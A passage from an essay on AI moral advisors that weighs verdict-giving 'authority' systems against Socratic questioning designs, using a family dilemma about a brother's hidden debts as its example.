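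Landes, Voinea and Uszkai still class this as an authority machine. The software applies the woman's ranking of loyalty over honesty but gives her no reason to question that ranking. She is unlikely to question it unprompted, because people tend to think their own values are better than other people's. If the software stopped working, she would be no better at making such decisions than she was before using it.

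They prefer the "Socratic" advisor that Lara and Deckers proposed in 2020, which questions users instead of telling them what to do. It might ask the woman what her brother was afraid of when he made her promise, or whether she would want to know about the debts if she were about to sign. She might then decide that she had promised only to spare him embarrassment, and that he never had a right to let their parents take on the risk without knowing about it.

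A question can also imply a moral judgment, as in Landes, Voinea and Uszkai's example, "are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" The designer of a Socratic advisor chooses which questions it asks, and users may find a slant in those questions harder to notice than one in an open recommendation. Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor at least makes its starting principles explicit. Conversely, a plain statement can prompt reflection if the user treats it as a claim to test. The user's attitude therefore matters as much as the wording, and designers can only partly control that attitude. The advisor has to seem worth listening to, but not so authoritative that people stop thinking.

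The experiments suggest that this will be difficult. People will follow a recommendation that comes without reasons, so a Socratic advisor that revealed its opinion might still become an authority. Many people may also not want to be questioned. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai acknowledge that moral reflection is tiring and can be uncomfortable, and people who can choose tend to prefer a chatbot that agrees with them.

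Their preference for questions also depends on their goal for an advisor, moral enhancement, which they define as improving people's motivation to do what is right. The woman's parents might care more about whether she warns them in time than about her moral growth. If a man asks whether he may read his girlfriend's messages because he feels jealous, gentle questions could lead him to think the matter is more open than it is.

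A sensible compromise would be to give verdicts where nearly all reasonable people agree and ask questions where they don't. The model would have to be able to tell these cases apart, which is roughly what Brophy means by metaethical awareness. In the same conversation, a chatbot could tell the woman that her parents should not sign the lease without knowing about the debts, and then ask whether her brother would tell them himself if she gave him until Friday.
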